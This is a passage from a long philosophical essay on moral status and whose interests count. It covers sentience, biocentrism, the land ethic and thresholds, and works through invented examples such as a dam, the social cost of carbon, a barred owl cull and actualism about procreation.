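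Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status, have tried to use relationships without this partiality. A piano beginner who slowly presses the right keys under a teacher's guidance is partly doing what a pianist does. Similarly, a baby who plays "I smile, then you smile" with her father is partly following a rule, because he is guiding her towards reasoning. Many people with severe impairments can do something similar with a carer, who can reasonably use full human development as a standard even if the person will never reach it. A dog can't do this, because a dog can flourish without such development. In their view, the capacity belongs to the baby herself, so even a Martian has to respect it.

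This proposal fits the commonsense view unusually well. Jaworska and Tannenbaum concede that it shows only that the baby's status is higher than the dog's, which may be less than full moral status. The proposal also depends on what counts as flourishing for a human and for a dog, which seems to bring back species membership and the problem raised by the Superchimps.

### Sentience

Ruth relies on sentience. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, uses "sentientism" for the view that all and only sentient beings deserve moral concern. Callicott (1980), in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair*, defends a different view but summarizes the usual argument for sentientism, which is that pain is bad whoever suffers it, and that the ability to reason or speak is as irrelevant to whether a being's pain matters as skin colour is to whether a person should be free.

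Another argument ties having interests to being able to feel, since it is hard to see how anything could matter to a being that feels nothing. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, gives the example of a rock, which is no worse off when a hammer shatters it. He traces this thought to the philosopher Peter Railton, who argued that what is good for a person must be something they could find at least somewhat attractive.

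Sentientism counts dogs and every conscious human, including babies. It excludes humans who will never be conscious, such as babies born without the higher brain, but people disagree about their status anyway. The main commonsense objection is that sentientism gives dogs the same status as people. Sentientists such as Singer, who gives equal consideration to equal interests, can again reply that a human usually loses more by dying. This reply works for a typical adult, but when a human's capacities and prospects are like a dog's, both lose about as much by dying, and the reply no longer explains why we should treat them differently.

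Many sentientists accept this and conclude that people are wrong about dogs. History partly supports them, since societies have often denied moral status to foreigners, women and racial minorities. But someone who is more certain that humans outrank dogs than that sentience is the right ground can reject sentientism instead. Both positions are consistent, and the facts about dogs do not settle which belief to give up.

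### Being alive

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that sentientists wrongly exclude living things that can't feel. He called a being morally *considerable* if it deserves any weight in a moral decision, and he called the amount of weight it deserves its moral *significance*. In the notation from the trout example, a being is considerable if *w* is above 0, and its significance is *w*. So someone can give an oak moral weight without thinking that felling it is nearly as bad as killing a person. Goodpaster also accepted that people can't always act on respect for all life, because they have to eat.

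His main argument uses a premise that many sentientists share, that morality is about benefits and harms. An oak needs water and light, grows new wood over its wounds, and may die if a builder cuts through its roots. It would have these needs even if people had no use for oaks. The builder therefore harms the oak, although it feels nothing.

Goodpaster added that pleasure and pain probably evolved because they help animals stay alive. He thought it odd to treat feeling as the only thing that matters if its function is to protect something else. This part of the argument is weaker, because a thing's origin doesn't determine its importance. Affection between parents may have evolved because it helps children survive, but it matters to childless couples too.

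Paul Taylor gave a fuller account of the oak's good in *Respect for Nature* (1986), which also contains rules for conflicts between humans and other organisms. He called every organism a "teleological centre of life". Acampora's *Towards a Philosophic Appraisal of Plants* quotes his definition of an organism as a unified system of goal-oriented activities that constantly tend to maintain its existence. Taylor meant that some things are good or bad for a tree, not that it tries to survive or minds dying. He thought a forester could discover what those things are whether or not she cares about trees.

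Taylor also argued that humans are not superior to other organisms. *Species Equality and Moral Theory* lists his premises: humans belong to the Earth's community of life, they depend on other organisms within a system of interdependence, and other organisms are also teleological centres of life. These premises are mostly biology, and a conclusion about worth does not follow from them alone. Taylor tried to support that conclusion by arguing that people rank reasoning above other abilities only from a human standpoint, whereas climbing would rank first if judged by a monkey's needs. That is a good reply to someone who ranks the oak below humans because it can't reason, but it does not give Karl a reason to count the oak.

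Bruckner, like Korsgaard, separates plants from cars because plants maintain themselves, whereas an engine does not change its own oil. He calls this property autopoiesis and stresses that organisms adapt to their surroundings as they maintain themselves. Bean plants, for example, grow thicker stems in windy places. When a kudu, a kind of antelope, eats an acacia's leaves, both that tree and untouched acacias nearby release poisonous tannins. Bruckner concludes that plants have interests even if they are not interested in anything, just as a person has an interest in healthy gut bacteria without ever thinking about them. A sentientist will answer that the bacteria matter only because illness would spoil or shorten the life that the person experiences.

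Bruckner's account also applies to some machines. He imagines a self-driving car that has no feelings but charges itself, changes its own brake fluid and drives to a garage when a part wears out. He accepts that such a car would have a good of its own. Some people will take that as a reason to return to sentience as the test for whose interests count.

He also considers the objection that if plants have interests, mowing a lawn is a moral horror. His first reply is that a benefit to someone does not always give other people a moral reason to help. A successful robbery may be good for the robber, but nobody has to help with it. His second reply is that any reason to protect a plant may be extremely weak. Here he borrows the philosopher Gwen Bradford's idea that a good that nobody experiences is worth very little. For instance, if a founder's company reaches its target value only after her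 death, the achievement adds much less to her life than it would have if she had been alive.

The second reply fits Goodpaster's distinction, because it makes the oak morally considerable but hardly significant. The first is a problem for biocentrism, the view that every living thing is a moral patient. If having a good does not always give others a reason, a biocentrist still has to explain why an oak's good gives them one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to environmentalists who use a broad notion of interests.

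Biocentrists often appeal to examples. In *Theories of Moral Considerability*, Spelman (2022) describes the last person on Earth cutting down the last redwood for no good reason. Many people feel that this is wrong, even though no human or animal will miss the tree. But Bruckner finds it plausible that the last person alive would have no reason to spare great paintings if the canvases could keep the firewood dry. And someone who wants to save the redwood may think only that it is magnificent, not that felling it wrongs the tree.

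### Do plants feel?

If plants can feel, sentientists have to count them too. Acampora describes several philosophers and biologists who attribute some kind of mind to plants. Chauncy Maher argues that any living thing that maintains itself and adapts has a minimal mind, because some things in its surroundings are significant for it. Matthew Hall goes further and calls plants intentional, intelligent agents. These claims depend heavily on how such terms are defined. A plant can respond to light and damage in complicated ways, and "mind" in Maher's sense may not include pleasure or pain.

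In 2016 the biologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported an experiment on whether pea seedlings can learn. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, where a breeze from a fan indicated which arm the light would come from. When they later used the fan alone, most of the trained seedlings grew towards the arm where the breeze predicted light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and blind scoring, and in 2020 reported no evidence of learning. Even clear evidence of learning would not have shown that peas feel anything, since learning may be possible without feeling.

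Lincoln Taiz and other plant biologists argued in 2019 that consciousness in animals appears to require a brain, and that plants have no comparable structures. Defenders of plant sentience answer that a very different body might produce feeling in a different way. Frederick Lubbe and Kenny Castillo Alfonzo, whose 2024 paper Acampora discusses, conclude that we can't determine with present tools whether plants experience anything. Acampora accepts that plants are intelligent in that they process information, but he rejects the claim that they make choices or have selves. He would still give their interests some weight, though less than those of animals.

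The evidence that oaks can feel is much weaker than the evidence for trout, which have brains and nerves. Godfrey-Smith leans towards thinking that feeling, which is conspicuous in three evolutionary lines, also exists in fainter forms in other groups. If he is right, sentientism may have no sharp boundary between beings whose interests count and those whose interests don't.

### Species, rivers and mountains

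A morality that counts every living thing would count each trout but not its species or the lake it lives in. The American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed a wider view, the land ethic, in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He thought that ethics grows out of membership in a community of interdependent parts. People had gradually extended ethics from their own households to whole societies, and he wanted them to extend it next to soils, waters, plants and animals. Humans would become ordinary citizens of this community instead of its conquerors. Leopold considered an action right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole community.

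Callicott argues that the land ethic is a different kind of theory from animal liberation, although it can look like the same theory extending rights from animals to plants and eventually to rocks. Leopold loved hunting and published cheerful memories of it in the same book as the land ethic. Callicott concludes that he was neither stupid nor a hypocrite, because the land ethic permits hunting. Leopold worried about eroding slopes and vanishing species, but showed little interest in the suffering of hens on factory farms.

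Callicott therefore describes a dispute with three sides. "Ethical humanists" count only humans, "humane moralists" count every individual that can suffer, and followers of Leopold give priority to the health of the whole community. On the last view, Karl would do much more wrong by draining the lake than by causing one trout pain.

Many philosophers object that a mountain has no welfare to harm. An oak maintains itself, so we can say what is bad for it. A mountain does not repair itself after quarrying, and no shape is better for it than another. Leopold wrote about mountains where deer stripped the bushes and young trees after people had killed the wolves. We can explain everything that went wrong there as harm to plants, animals and people, without adding a harm to the mountain.

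Ecosystems are a harder case. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson argued that species and ecosystems have interests of their own, and a forest often recovers after a fire, which looks a little like healing. But the recovery may be only the combined effect of many organisms growing and reproducing, without the forest having a good of its own.

A defender of the land ethic can reply that a thing may be valuable for its own sake without having any welfare. Some philosophers suggest that a natural object has moral status because nobody designed it for a purpose, though that would also give moral status to every pebble. According to *The Moral Worth of Creatures*, Callicott thinks that conscious subjects, ultimately human ones, confer this kind of value on nature, while the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks that it exists without them.

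If Callicott is right, the mountain's value depends on people who value it. He can appeal to feelings that most humans share, but Karl might not have them, and nothing about the mountain would show that Karl was mistaken. This would support step 3, at least for mountains. Rolston's view would avoid that result, but he has to explain how something can have value when nothing matters to it. *The Moral Worth of Creatures* argues that he fails to explain this, and that his theory cannot support the moral significance he gives to nonconscious living things. A legislature can make a river a legal person, but that does not settle whether the river counts morally.

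### How much is enough?

People who agree on a ground, such as sentience or reasoning, must still decide how much of it a being needs, because both come in degrees. Floris and Timmer (2025) argue in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status* that theories of moral status need a threshold and that its exact position is always arbitrary. If level *x* is enough, some slightly lower level is not, and nobody can explain why such a small difference should matter.

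The usual reply is that the threshold is only vague. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but some people clearly are tall. We could treat borderline beings with caution. Floris and Timmer answer that the vague zone must have edges, or it would spread along the whole scale, and that these edges are arbitrary too. They also think that vagueness is less acceptable when the stakes are high. Telling children they can play outside until dark does no harm, but a threshold for moral status may determine whether it is permissible to kill a being for its organs. McMahan has proposed an intermediate status for beings near the line, but this intermediate band has two edges of its own, and Ebert (2018) argues in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that the proposal does not solve the problem.

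Another reply relies on properties that a being either has or lacks, just as water can be warmer or colder but freezes at 0°C at normal pressure. Floris and Timmer point out that physics explains why water freezes at that temperature, but no law explains why autonomy should begin at one level of memory and understanding rather than a slightly lower one. Even being alive depends on a list of other properties. Taylor included reproduction, but mules are alive and normally sterile, so someone has to decide what the list requires.

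The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that any degree of autonomy gives a being some standing, and that more autonomy brings stronger rights. On this view, some humans have stronger rights than others. We could avoid this problem by giving equal status to every being with any autonomy, but then, strangely, a creature that makes one simple choice every ten years, such as to have lunch now, would be the equal of an adult human.

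Floris and Timmer would keep the threshold but make it matter less. On an imaginary scale of mental capacity, a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10, and the threshold is 5. On a typical theory, the child's interests count for far more than the dolphin's because only the child is above the threshold. But nobody can say why the threshold should be 5 and not 4, which would include the dolphin. Floris and Timmer conclude that the child's interests should count only moderately more than the dolphin's, perhaps twice as much.

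If the child and the adult have equal status, the adult's interests also count only moderately more than the dolphin's. So we can't hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above every animal. Floris and Timmer keep the first claim and give up the second.

Someone who thinks that being human matters in itself could refuse to put the child and the dolphin on the same scale, but would then have to address the case of the Superchimps. A more promising objection is that where a line falls can be partly arbitrary even when the things on either side of it differ greatly. Floris and Timmer can accept this for beings far from the line. An adult human and a pebble are on opposite sides of any sensible threshold, and we can see that without choosing an exact number.

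Their argument therefore supports step 3 mainly for beings near the threshold. If trout are only barely sentient, there may be no fact about which side of the threshold they fall on, and Ruth and Karl would have to choose. But on Floris and Timmer's view, that choice should only modestly affect how much weight the trout's pain gets.

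## How much do verdicts change when different beings are counted?

The verdict on Karl's fishing changes only once, from permitted to wrong, as the weight given to a trout's pain rises. A dam is a better test of whether counting more beings always makes morality stricter, because it helps some beings and harms others.

### An invented dam

Suppose a town of 100 people wants to dam a river for cheap electricity, which would be worth 10 units of welfare to each resident. The dam would take water from 50 people downstream, who would lose 24 units each. The new lake would benefit 1,000 fish and frogs by 1 unit each, but it would also flood 2,000 plants, which would lose 1 unit each. These numbers are invented, and the example simply assumes that a unit means the same for a person, a frog and a plant.

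Let *v*(*x*) be the dam's effect on a being *x*, and let *D* again be the set of beings that count. On a simple utilitarian calculation, the value of the dam is

*V*(*D*) = the sum of *v*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*,

and the town should build if the total is above 0.

| Who counts | Calculation | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 100 × 10 | +1,000 | Build |
| All humans | 1,000 − (50 × 24) | −200 | Don't build |
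| Humans and animals | −200 + (1,000 × 1) | +800 | Build |
| All living things | 800 − (2,000 × 1) | −1,200 | Don't build |

The verdict reverses at every step. Adding a group reverses it whenever the group's combined gain or loss has the opposite sign to the existing total and is larger in size. The 2,000 plants do this even though none of them loses more than 1 unit. The number of reversals also depends on the order in which groups are added. If the town added plants before animals, the totals would be +1,000, −200, −2,200 and −1,200, and the verdict would change only once.

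People often describe a wider moral circle as extending protection to more beings. For the people downstream, it can do the opposite. They are safe as long as only humans count, but they lose their water once the animals count too, although nobody has stopped counting them or reduced their weight. In a sum, every new member of the circle is a possible rival to the old ones. (Giving the groups unequal weights would change the totals again.)

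Now suppose that the river has a right to flow. A right of this kind is a veto, so nobody has to work out how many units the river would lose. The town may build only if *V*(*D*) is above 0 *and* the river keeps flowing. Even if the dam served a million residents and the total came to almost 10 million, the town still could not build it. A milder right might give way when the total is large enough, say above 5,000. That has the same effect as subtracting 5,000 units from the sum, and someone has to choose that number.

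Vetoes can also conflict. If a child downstream has a right to protection from floods, and only the dam would provide it, the town will violate a right whether or not it builds the dam.

### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

Governments do similar calculations in money before they approve dams, roads and pollution rules. Economists call this cost-benefit analysis, and a person has *standing* if the analysis includes their gains and losses. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their difficult cases include foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. For example, a new lock on a shed protects the owner's bicycle but is bad for the thief who would have taken it. If the thief's loss counts in full, it offsets the owner's gain, and the lock may not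 be worth its price.

Whittington and MacRae describe several ways of giving someone standing, and different ways would suit different parties affected by the dam. The residents could take part in the decision. An analyst could count the preferences of the people downstream by asking how much they would pay to keep their water. A biologist could estimate the effect on the welfare of the frogs, which have no preferences about the dam. A guardian could represent the river, though the river could not choose the guardian.

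*Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that most government agencies give analysts only permissive or vague guidance on whose interests to count. It divides the problem into where the boundary of the analysis lies, who inside it counts, and what effects count. The last part needs separate treatment because most people would count a thief's broken leg but not the thief's disappointment at losing a stolen bicycle.

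The orthodox approach for a national government is to count the whole of society, or at least the country's legal citizens. According to Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, the apparent reason is that benefits should count only for the people whose taxes pay for the project. That is a reasonable answer to a foreigner who complains of being left out of a free concert, but a poor one to a foreigner whose well has run dry because of someone else's dam, since paying for a project does not entitle taxpayers to ignore the harm it does to others.

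Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, hoped to resolve particular cases by examining the method's value assumptions. A common defence of the method is that when the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The dam poses a problem for this defence. If humans and animals count, the total is +800, but the residents gain only 1,000 and the people downstream lose 1,200, so the other 200 in compensation would have to come from the frogs. An economist could reply that only those who can pay or receive payment have standing, which would exclude the frogs. It would also exclude babies unless their parents acted for them, and if parents can act for babies, a guardian could presumably act for a frog.

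### What does a ton of carbon dioxide cost?

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole world, wherever it is emitted. The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate, in money, of the long-run damage caused by one extra ton. To calculate it, economists run a model of the world's climate and economy, then run it again with an extra ton of emissions. The extra ton raises the temperature very slightly, which affects harvests, health, flood damage and the cost of heating and cooling. They then convert these effects into dollars.

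US officials have published the results of counting two different groups. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, compared estimates from before and after a 2017 policy change. All its figures are in 2018 dollars per metric ton and use a 3% discount rate.

| Year of emission | Damage worldwide | Damage in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 |
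| 2030 | $60 | $8 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 |

Suppose a new rule for power stations would cost $20 for every ton of carbon dioxide it prevents. In 2020, the rule's benefits would have easily exceeded its costs if damage anywhere counted, but not if only damage in the United States did. The verdict would have changed in the same way for any rule that cost between $7 and $50 a ton, even if both calculations used the same climate models.

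The 2017 policy also changed the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce a future cost for each year that passes before it occurs. Officials used rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% before 2017, and 3% and 7% afterwards. Damage of $1,000 in 50 years' time is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰, or about $228, today at a rate of 3%, but only about $34 at 7%. For damage that far in the future, moving from 3% to 7% shrinks the figure almost as much as ignoring the rest of the world does. Comparing an old worldwide figure at 3% with a new domestic one at 7% would combine both effects, so the table keeps the rate fixed.

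A high discount rate can be another way of leaving people out, since many of the victims of future warming are not yet born. But an economist may also discount because money invested today will grow, or because people in 2100 will probably be richer, so losing a dollar will matter less to them. Sidgwick thought the happiness of future people was worth as much as ours, and he could accept both of those reasons. He would have objected only to counting a person's pain for less because it comes later.

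The officials who chose the worldwide figure before 2017 had reasons besides concern for foreigners. GAO reports that they said the United States could not solve climate change alone, and that they found few reliable estimates for single countries. Someone who cares only about Americans could use the worldwide figure for the first reason, hoping that other governments would in turn count damage in America. Similarly, John's veganism spares animals for the sake of humans. We therefore can't tell who officials think matters from the figure their government uses.

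Even for the worldwide figure, economists mainly count costs to people, such as lost crops and flooded houses. A heatwave that kills a million wild birds adds to the total only if someone would have paid to have the birds around.

Under President Biden, the official figure rose to $190 a ton, according to Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. A lower discount rate and newer research on damage also contributed to the increase, so counting harm to foreigners explains only part of the gap between $7 and $190. In May 2025 President Trump's acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark, revoked the figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies that occasions to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions would be "few to none". He said that agencies legally required to consider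 emissions should look only at effects within the United States unless the law requires more.

Clark argues that American regulators should put Americans' interests first, which is a claim about who counts or who comes first. Clark also argues that the estimates are too uncertain to use, because nobody can predict economic growth, population or technology so far ahead. This second argument applies to floods in Louisiana as much as to floods in Bangladesh, and someone who counts every human equally could accept it. But an analysis that gives a dollar figure for the cost of a rule and none for the damage the rule prevents is likely to have the same result as one that sets the damage at zero.

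US policy moved further in this direction in 2026. On 14 September the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2026) announced the repeal of most of the 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power stations and proposed to rescind every remaining greenhouse gas standard for the power sector. According to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, the repeal took effect on 16 November, and EPA puts the savings at $160 billion. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, accuse the agency of using that figure to hide one of $2.2 trillion. They work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing to stop the repeal. The court case is mainly about what the Clean Air Act allows and which technologies power stations can reasonably use, rather than about moral circles.

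### Shooting owls to save owls

The arguments over carbon are about which humans to count. People who all want to count something besides humans disagree about a US plan to shoot barred owls.

Barred owls come from eastern North America and reached the Pacific Northwest during the twentieth century. They are larger and more aggressive than northern spotted owls and have pushed them out of many of the old forests that loggers had left. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. There is good evidence that shooting works. In a field experiment that the ecologist David Wiens and his colleagues published in 2021, spotted owls declined by about 12% a year where barred owls remained and hardly at all where the researchers removed them. Opponents challenged the plan in court and in Congress,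 where the Senate rejected a resolution to cancel it by 72 votes to 25 in October 2025.

The American philosopher Tom Regan gave a clear reason to oppose a cull like this. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that individual animals have rights but species do not. Being rare doesn't strengthen a spotted owl's claim to life, just as belonging to a small nation doesn't strengthen a person's. Regan thought Leopold's land ethic could allow people to sacrifice individuals for the good of the ecological community, which he called "environmental fascism". On his view, a barred owl's right is a veto, like the river's right to flow, so even a much smaller cull would be wrong.

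Someone who gives priority to species will probably reach the opposite verdict, because barred owls are common across half a continent and will survive the cull, while northern spotted owls may go extinct. Callicott had this conflict in mind when he separated the land ethic from animal liberation. But the northern spotted owl is a subspecies, and other spotted owls live further south, so a person who counts only full species has a weaker reason to shoot barred owls. A person who values natural processes may see nothing wrong with one owl replacing another, or may answer that the process was not very natural, because settlers changed the landscape that the barred owls crossed.

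A utilitarian who counts individual animals has a harder calculation than Regan. If only owls count, the plan looks bad, since it kills hundreds of thousands of birds to help a far smaller number. But barred owls live closer together than spotted owls and eat a wider range of prey, including frogs, crayfish and smaller owls. If these prey are counted too, shooting one barred owl may save hundreds of lives. Whether that is good depends on what those lives are like and how they would otherwise end. The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argued in 2023 that the evidence does not establish that wild animals typically suffer more than they enjoy. Counting the prey may therefore reverse the utilitarian verdict, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether it does.

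Catia Faria and Eze Paez concluded in 2019 that nobody can consistently accept both animal ethics and environmental ethics, because the two have incompatible criteria for who counts. The legal scholar Werner Scholtz saw more room for agreement, arguing in 2024 that giving rights to wild animals need not forbid the removal of invasive species. His argument would support the Fish and Wildlife Service only if a bird that spread across its own continent counts as invasive.

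### When the choice decides who exists

In all these cases the beings exist or soon will, and people disagree about which of them to count. But some choices also determine who will ever exist. A natural rule for such choices is to count everyone who exists now or will exist in the future, and to ignore people who never will, such as the children a childless couple could have had, because they can't have complaints.

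Philosophers call this view *moral actualism*. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) defines it as the view that an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as that of any alternative. It seems to explain two beliefs that most people hold, together known as the procreation asymmetry: it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but not wrong to refrain from creating one who would be happy.

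Under actualism, only the interests of people who actually exist at some time count. Suppose a couple know that any child they have would lead a short life of constant pain. If they have the child, the child's interests count, and they have acted wrongly because never existing would have been better for the child. If they don't have the child, there is no actual child whose interests count against having one, so having the child would have been permissible. Whether creating the child is wrong therefore depends on whether they do it.

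Under actualism, whether it would be wrong for a couple to have a child depends on whether they go on to have it, which is very strange, because they want the answer while they are still deciding. The problem is worse if they must choose between creating a miserable child and creating a different, even more miserable one. Whichever child they create will be the actual one, and the other option would have been better for that child. Actualism then implies that they should have created the other child, even if that child would have suffered more.

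Caspar Hare (not R. M. Hare, who defended universal prescriptions) called this view "strong actualism" in *Voices from another world* (2007). He contrasted it with "weak actualism", which judges each act by the interests of the people who would exist if someone performed it. On this view, creating the miserable child is wrong whether or not anyone does it, because if the child existed, another option would have been better for that child. This solves the first problem, but in the choice between two miserable children, weak actualism condemns both options, even the one with less suffering.

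Spencer proposes a different repair in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. He calls an option *elusively* permissible if it is permissible only when nobody chooses it, and he denies that any option can be like this. He does accept that an option can be permissible only when someone chooses it. His "stable actualism" tests whether an option is best for the people who actually exist and whether it is best for those who would exist if the agent chose it. When some option passes both tests, only options that pass both are permissible. Creating a miserable child fails the second test even if nobody does it. A couple who could have a happy child but remain childless act permissibly. If they do have the child, then they ought to have done so, which means the duty to create a happy child exists only when someone has fulfilled it.

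Campbell and Kaczmarek think all these theories fail, and offer a case about a woman called Wilma. Any child of hers, whom they call Pebbles, will be miserable unless Wilma first undergoes a cure that greatly reduces her own well-being. The numbers below are units of well-being.

| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | Does not exist |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
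| Have the cure, then Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only actual person involved. The best option for her was to have Pebbles without the cure, so both of Hare's versions of actualism imply that she acted wrongly. If she does have Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too. The total is 11, but with the cure it would have been 12, so again she acted wrongly. She avoids acting wrongly only if she has Pebbles after the cure. Both of Spencer's suggested ways of completing his theory also forbid her to stay childless. Actualism was supposed to explain why nobody has to create happy children, but here it requires Wilma to create one, even though this leaves her far worse off than staying childless.

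Gustafsson (2024) adds that a utilitarianism restricted to the actual population can prescribe choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter. Counting everyone who would exist under *any* of the options keeps the set of people counted the same whichever option is chosen, but then a happy child's lost life counts against staying childless, which threatens the permission not to have children. Campbell and Kaczmarek prefer other approaches, such as theories that require people to minimize harm, though they admit that these also have problems.

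The dam case shows why this matters outside the family. In a version that ignores the plants, the 1,000 water animals will exist only if the town builds, and their lives will be worth 1 unit each to them. If the town builds, the animals are actual, the total for building is +800, and actualism implies that building is right. If it doesn't build, only the humans are actual, the total for building is −200, and actualism implies that not building is right. The town will have chosen correctly whatever it does. Spencer can accept this, since he allows that a choice can make itself permissible. The people downstream might reasonably want a better explanation of why they lost their water. The rule "count whoever exists" lets the town decide whether the animals count, although it seems to take that decision away from the chooser.

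### Choices on which every circle agrees

Many choices do not depend on whose interests count. Suppose a factory valve is leaking poison into a river, and a worker upstream can close it by hand without loss to anyone. Closing it is better for the residents, the people downstream, the fish and the plants. Since every group gains, the total is positive whichever groups count, and no weighting can make it negative unless it treats a being's gain as a loss. Someone who believes the river has a right to flow would have no objection either.

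Different circles can give the same verdict even when some beings lose. The core is the set of beings that every seriously defended circle includes, such as living human adults. If an act harms the core more than it could possibly benefit all the disputed beings together, it is wrong on every circle. Suppose the factory dumps its waste to save a little money, which leaves people 500 units worse off overall, and the only disputed beings that gain are some algae, which gain 50 in total. The net harm is then at least 450 units, whether or not the algae count and however many other victims are included. Killing a person to pay for a holiday is wrong on every circle for much the same reason, and a believer in rights would reach that verdict without adding up harms and benefits.

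Campaigns sometimes depend on this kind of overlap. In 1988, eight years after describing the quarrel between animal liberation and the land ethic, Callicott urged the two sides to work together against practices that harm both animals and the environment. They could oppose a farm that harmed both hens and a watershed without first agreeing on which matters more.

The overlap shrinks as more beings are counted, because it gets harder to find an act that harms none of them. Even boiling water for tea kills bacteria. A biocentrist can still make tea, but only by deciding that bacteria count for very little.

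## If many kinds of beings count, whose interests come first?

A biocentrist who boils water for tea puts a person's small pleasure ahead of the lives of the bacteria in it. Anyone whose moral circle includes more than one kind of being has to decide whose interests come first, and people with the same circle can decide differently.

Take the invented dam again, and suppose the whole town agrees to count humans and animals and nothing else. The dam costs humans 200 units overall and gives 1,000 fish and frogs 1 unit each. If an animal's unit has weight *w*, the total is

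*V* = −200 + 1,000*w*,

which is above 0 only if *w* is above 0.2. A resident who uses a weight of 0.3 will want to build and a neighbour who uses 0.1 will not, though they count the same beings and accept the same forecast.

Another resident might put humans strictly first. The town would then compare its options by their effects on people and consider the animals only to break a tie. People lose 200 units, so the town should not build, even if building would benefit a billion frogs. The same rule would allow the town to poison a billion frogs to gain 1 unit for people. In practice, this rule is hard to distinguish from leaving the animals out.

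People can have quite different reasons for giving an animal a low weight, and it helps to separate them:

*w* = *p* × *c* × *s*.

Here *p* is the probability that the animal feels anything, *c* is how strongly it can feel compared with a human, and *s* is its status, meaning how much a given amount of its welfare counts. In the dam example, frogs definitely feel and a unit is the same amount of welfare for a frog as for a person, so only *s* is left to choose. In real cases, people disagree about all three.

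### Equal consideration

Singer sets *s* at 1 for every animal that can feel. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he defended equal consideration of interests, the principle that equally strong interests count equally, whoever has them. If a unit of welfare is the same amount for a frog as for a person, the total is +800 and the town should build.

Equal consideration often leads to unequal treatment. Singer pointed out that a slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse. A blow hard enough to cause the horse as much pain would be as wrong as the slap. Needs differ too. A pig needs food, space and the company of other pigs, but it doesn't need to learn to read.

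In an extract from *The Moral Circle* (2025) on Lit Hub, Sebo imagines an animal rescue centre that can treat either an injured elephant or an injured ant. Someone who accepts Singer's principle can choose the elephant because its complex brain and long life give it more to lose. But someone else who accepts it can argue that we can judge each kind of life only by its own standards. On that view, neither the best elephant life nor the best ant life is better than the other, so the stakes are equal.

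Sebo then changes the numbers to ten elephants and ten million ants. Even if an elephant has more to lose than an ant, many small losses may add up to more than a few large ones. People who reject adding up losses this way would save the elephants no matter how many ants there were. They could also oppose the dam even if they gave frogs a weight of 1, because each frog gains only 1 unit and each person downstream loses 24.

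Both positions have awkward results. If we never add, a future with ten very happy people seems better than one with ten billion happy people. If we always add, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The English philosopher Derek Parfit called this second result the repugnant conclusion.

Sebo assumes in the extract that equal consideration is very likely correct. Singer argued for it by comparing a preference for one's own species with racism and sexism. That is a good argument against ranking beings by species alone, but it leaves open whether something else could make one being's pain matter more than another's equal pain.

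### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls Singer's position "unitarianism" because it gives the same status to every being that counts. He thinks that animals count, but for less than people, and that some animals count for less than others. His basic argument is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that, unless something prevents it, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more.

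A unitarian can accept the first premise and reject the second. A chess champion plans better than most people, but her toothache matters no more than an equally bad toothache in someone who plays poorly.

Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) also argues from cases about fairness. Suppose a poor woman's welfare is 60 and a thriving mouse's is 5, because no mouse can have much more than that. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worse off. On that view, if the mouse has the same status as the woman, it should come first whenever we could help either by the same amount. Kagan finds this absurd and avoids it by giving the mouse's welfare less weight. A unitarian could instead give up priority for the worse off or restrict it to people.

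Kagan considers multiplying a being's welfare by its status to get the value of that welfare. The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that this counts the capacity for welfare twice if status depends on that capacity. Suppose a frog can feel 0.3 times as strongly as a person, and we measure each frog's gain from the dam on a scale of what frogs can feel. A unitarian gets a total of −200 + 300 = +100 and builds the dam. If the frog's status is also 0.3 because it feels less strongly, its gain is multiplied by 0.09 instead of 0.3, and the total falls to −110. Kagan can reply that status also depends on other abilities, such as agency, but then he needs to explain why those abilities make a pain matter more.

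Kagan admits that his view has uncomfortable implications. There could be superior beings with a higher status than ours. Humans with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower one, although he would raise it somewhat because they could have been persons. Even ordinary adults differ in their mental abilities, so it seems they should differ slightly in status.

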